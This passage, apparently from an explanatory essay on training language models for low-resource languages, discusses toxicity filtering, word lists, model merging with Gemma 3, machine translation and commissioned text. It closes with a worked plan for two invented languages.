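The flagged documents were on average almost three times as long as the others, so scoring them in smaller pieces, as with forum threads, might have saved much of their text. Before the toxicity filter ran, two language-identification tools had already removed every document they did not label as Hindi with a confidence of at least 0.69, which probably excluded most Hindi written in Latin letters.

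The method needs a teacher model that works well in the language. Zamir and colleagues found that large models, including GPT-5, were less than half as accurate on exam questions in Inuktitut, which Inuit people speak in northern Canada, as in English. A model that performs so poorly in a language is unlikely to grade insults in it reliably. People can do the labelling instead. For Tigrinya, about 12,000 labelled comments were enough for a small model to beat the general-purpose models of the time.

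Word lists take even fewer resources, but their quality varies widely. The lists that El Attar and colleagues used have 141,000 entries for Russian and 133 for Hindi, which reflects how much work people have put into each list rather than how much speakers swear. The Tatar list consists partly of translated Russian expressions. Matching the words is also hard because Chinese has no spaces between words, Russian words change their endings, and people who write Hindi in Latin letters spell the same word in different ways.

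### Correcting the model afterwards

A developer can also keep the posts and reduce toxicity in post-training. Li and colleagues found that including some 4chan text in pretraining made toxicity easier to remove later, but they tested this only in English. That leaves open whether a correction made in English also works in other languages.

Zamir and colleagues provide some evidence from Chichewa and Māori. They took the base version of Google's Gemma 3, continued its pretraining on one of the languages together with English, and fine-tuned it on instructions. They then merged the result with Google's own chat version by combining the numbers that make up the models:

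merged = base + α × (chat − base) + β × (language model − base).

Merging needs no further training. For Chichewa, α was 0.4 and β was 0.6. If a model weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.60 in the chat version and 0.40 in the Chichewa model, the merged value is 0.50 + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.50) + 0.6 × (0.40 − 0.50) = 0.48.

| Model | RealToxicityPrompts (lower is better) | ToxiGen (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
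| Gemma 3 chat, 4 billion parameters | 0.35 | 81.5 |
| Chichewa model before merging | 4.79 | 42.5 |
| Chichewa model after merging | 1.44 | 77.6 |
| Gemma 3 chat, 12 billion parameters | 0.21 | 86.2 |
| Chichewa model before merging | 4.26 | 60.6 |
| Chichewa model after merging | 0.85 | 86.5 |

Zamir and colleagues removed toxic material from the training text, but the unmerged models still became more toxic. This is probably because they started from the base version, which had not received Google's safety training. Filtering the text did not make up for the missing safety training, but merging restored much of its effect.

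All these safety tests were in English. They show that a model can learn Chichewa without ruining its behavior in English, but they don't show how the merged model responds to an insult in Chichewa. Zamir and colleagues warn that people may get around safeguards by switching languages, and recommend separate safety tests and guard models for small languages.

El Attar and colleagues' results suggest that a model's ability to remove abuse transfers unevenly between languages. After fine-tuning on nine languages, Aya-101 scored 0.65 in French and 0.63 in Italian, but only 0.30 in Tatar and 0.26 in Hebrew. French and Italian were not among the nine, but they resemble Spanish, which was. The experiment measured how well a model cleans up other people's comments, not how politely it writes. Even so, the lowest-scoring languages are where a developer should be most cautious about trusting a correction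 made in English.

### Translated and commissioned text

Zamir and colleagues' experiments with Chichewa also show what other text can contribute. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model on four mixtures and averaged its scores on a dozen tests.

| Text used in continued pretraining | Average Chichewa score |
|---|---|
| None | 40.0 |
| Chichewa web text | 48.8 |
| The same, rewritten by a large model | 49.4 |
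| Rewritten Chichewa and English text | 49.6 |
| The same, plus English text machine-translated into Chichewa | 51.8 |

Ordinary web text produced about three quarters of the 12-point gain. Rewriting that text more clearly, which included removing toxic material, added less than a point, and adding machine translations added about two. Even the gain from translation may be overstated, because most of the tests were themselves machine-translated. A model trained on translated Chichewa may get better at answering translated Chichewa questions without writing the language more naturally.

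Translation also requires a system that already translates well. Zamir and colleagues compared five systems by translating English sentences into Chichewa and back. They chose a commercial service from Microsoft because its sentences came back closest to the originals. Speakers should still check the Chichewa itself, since a system could produce stilted Chichewa and still reproduce the English perfectly.

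Zamir and colleagues advise against training a model on a language with 5 million words of text or fewer. For Inuktitut, they built a translator from parliamentary records, children's books and news articles. Using it to translate exam questions from Inuktitut before giving them to GPT-4o raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 14.6 per cent. A chatbot would also have to translate its answers back into Inuktitut, which this test did not measure.

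Developers can also pay people to write new text, which comes with the writers' permission. Ten people who each write 1,000 words a day, 250 days a year, will produce 2.5 million words a year. At two tokens per word, that is 5 million tokens, which would enlarge a corpus of 50 million tokens by a tenth. In about eight weeks, the same writers could produce 750,000 tokens of questions and answers, the amount Zhou and colleagues used to fine-tune LIMA. Commissioned text is therefore most useful in fine-tuning, where a small amount of good writing makes a difference.

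### A choice for two invented languages

Suppose two languages, Velic and Sumari, each have one large forum where 5 per cent of posts are abusive and people often mix in English. Velic has 20 billion tokens of clean text and 2 billion of forum text. Sumari has 50 million of each.

According to the formula for repeated text, the Velic forum adds less than 1 per cent to the effective data in a training run of 60 billion tokens. The Sumari forum adds about 12 per cent if the model reads 400 million tokens of Sumari, and 31 per cent if it reads a billion.

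The Velic developer can use a strict filter, because removing even a third of the forum would shrink the corpus by only 3 per cent. Large models can probably grade a few hundred thousand Velic posts well enough to train a small classifier, as was done for Hindi. The developer could then repeat posts from riskier boards less often in training, as the GPT-NL team does with risky collections. Leaving out the whole forum would do little harm to the model's general knowledge, but the model would be trained on far less of the mixed language in which many people will write to it. The developer should therefore keep the remaining posts as written and add rewritten versions alongside them, if at all.

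For Sumari, the developer would start from an existing multilingual base model and keep most of the forum. Speakers could read a sample from each board, drop the worst boards and label about 12,000 comments to train a classifier. If the classifier were as good as the Tigrinya one and misjudged 13.3 per cent of abusive posts and the same share of harmless ones, then out of 1,000 posts it would catch 43 of the 50 abusive ones and wrongly flag 126 harmless ones. If the developer deleted every flagged post, about 0.8 per cent of the remaining posts would be abusive. The corpus would have roughly 92 million tokens, compared with 50 million without the forum.

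Masking the flagged posts instead would keep the 126 harmless ones as context. This is reasonable to try, though nobody has shown that it works in such a small corpus. The developer could also add machine-translated text, if Sumari speakers found it natural enough, and merge the resulting model with the chat version of the original model. Before release, speakers would have to test the model for abuse in Sumari, because English tests could miss it.

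The plan depends on how much of the forum is abusive. If 40 per cent of the posts on Sumari's forum were abusive, the same classifier would leave 53 abusive posts among the 573 it kept, or about 9 per cent. The developer would then do better to use only boards that speakers had approved, or to leave out the forum if they had approved none.
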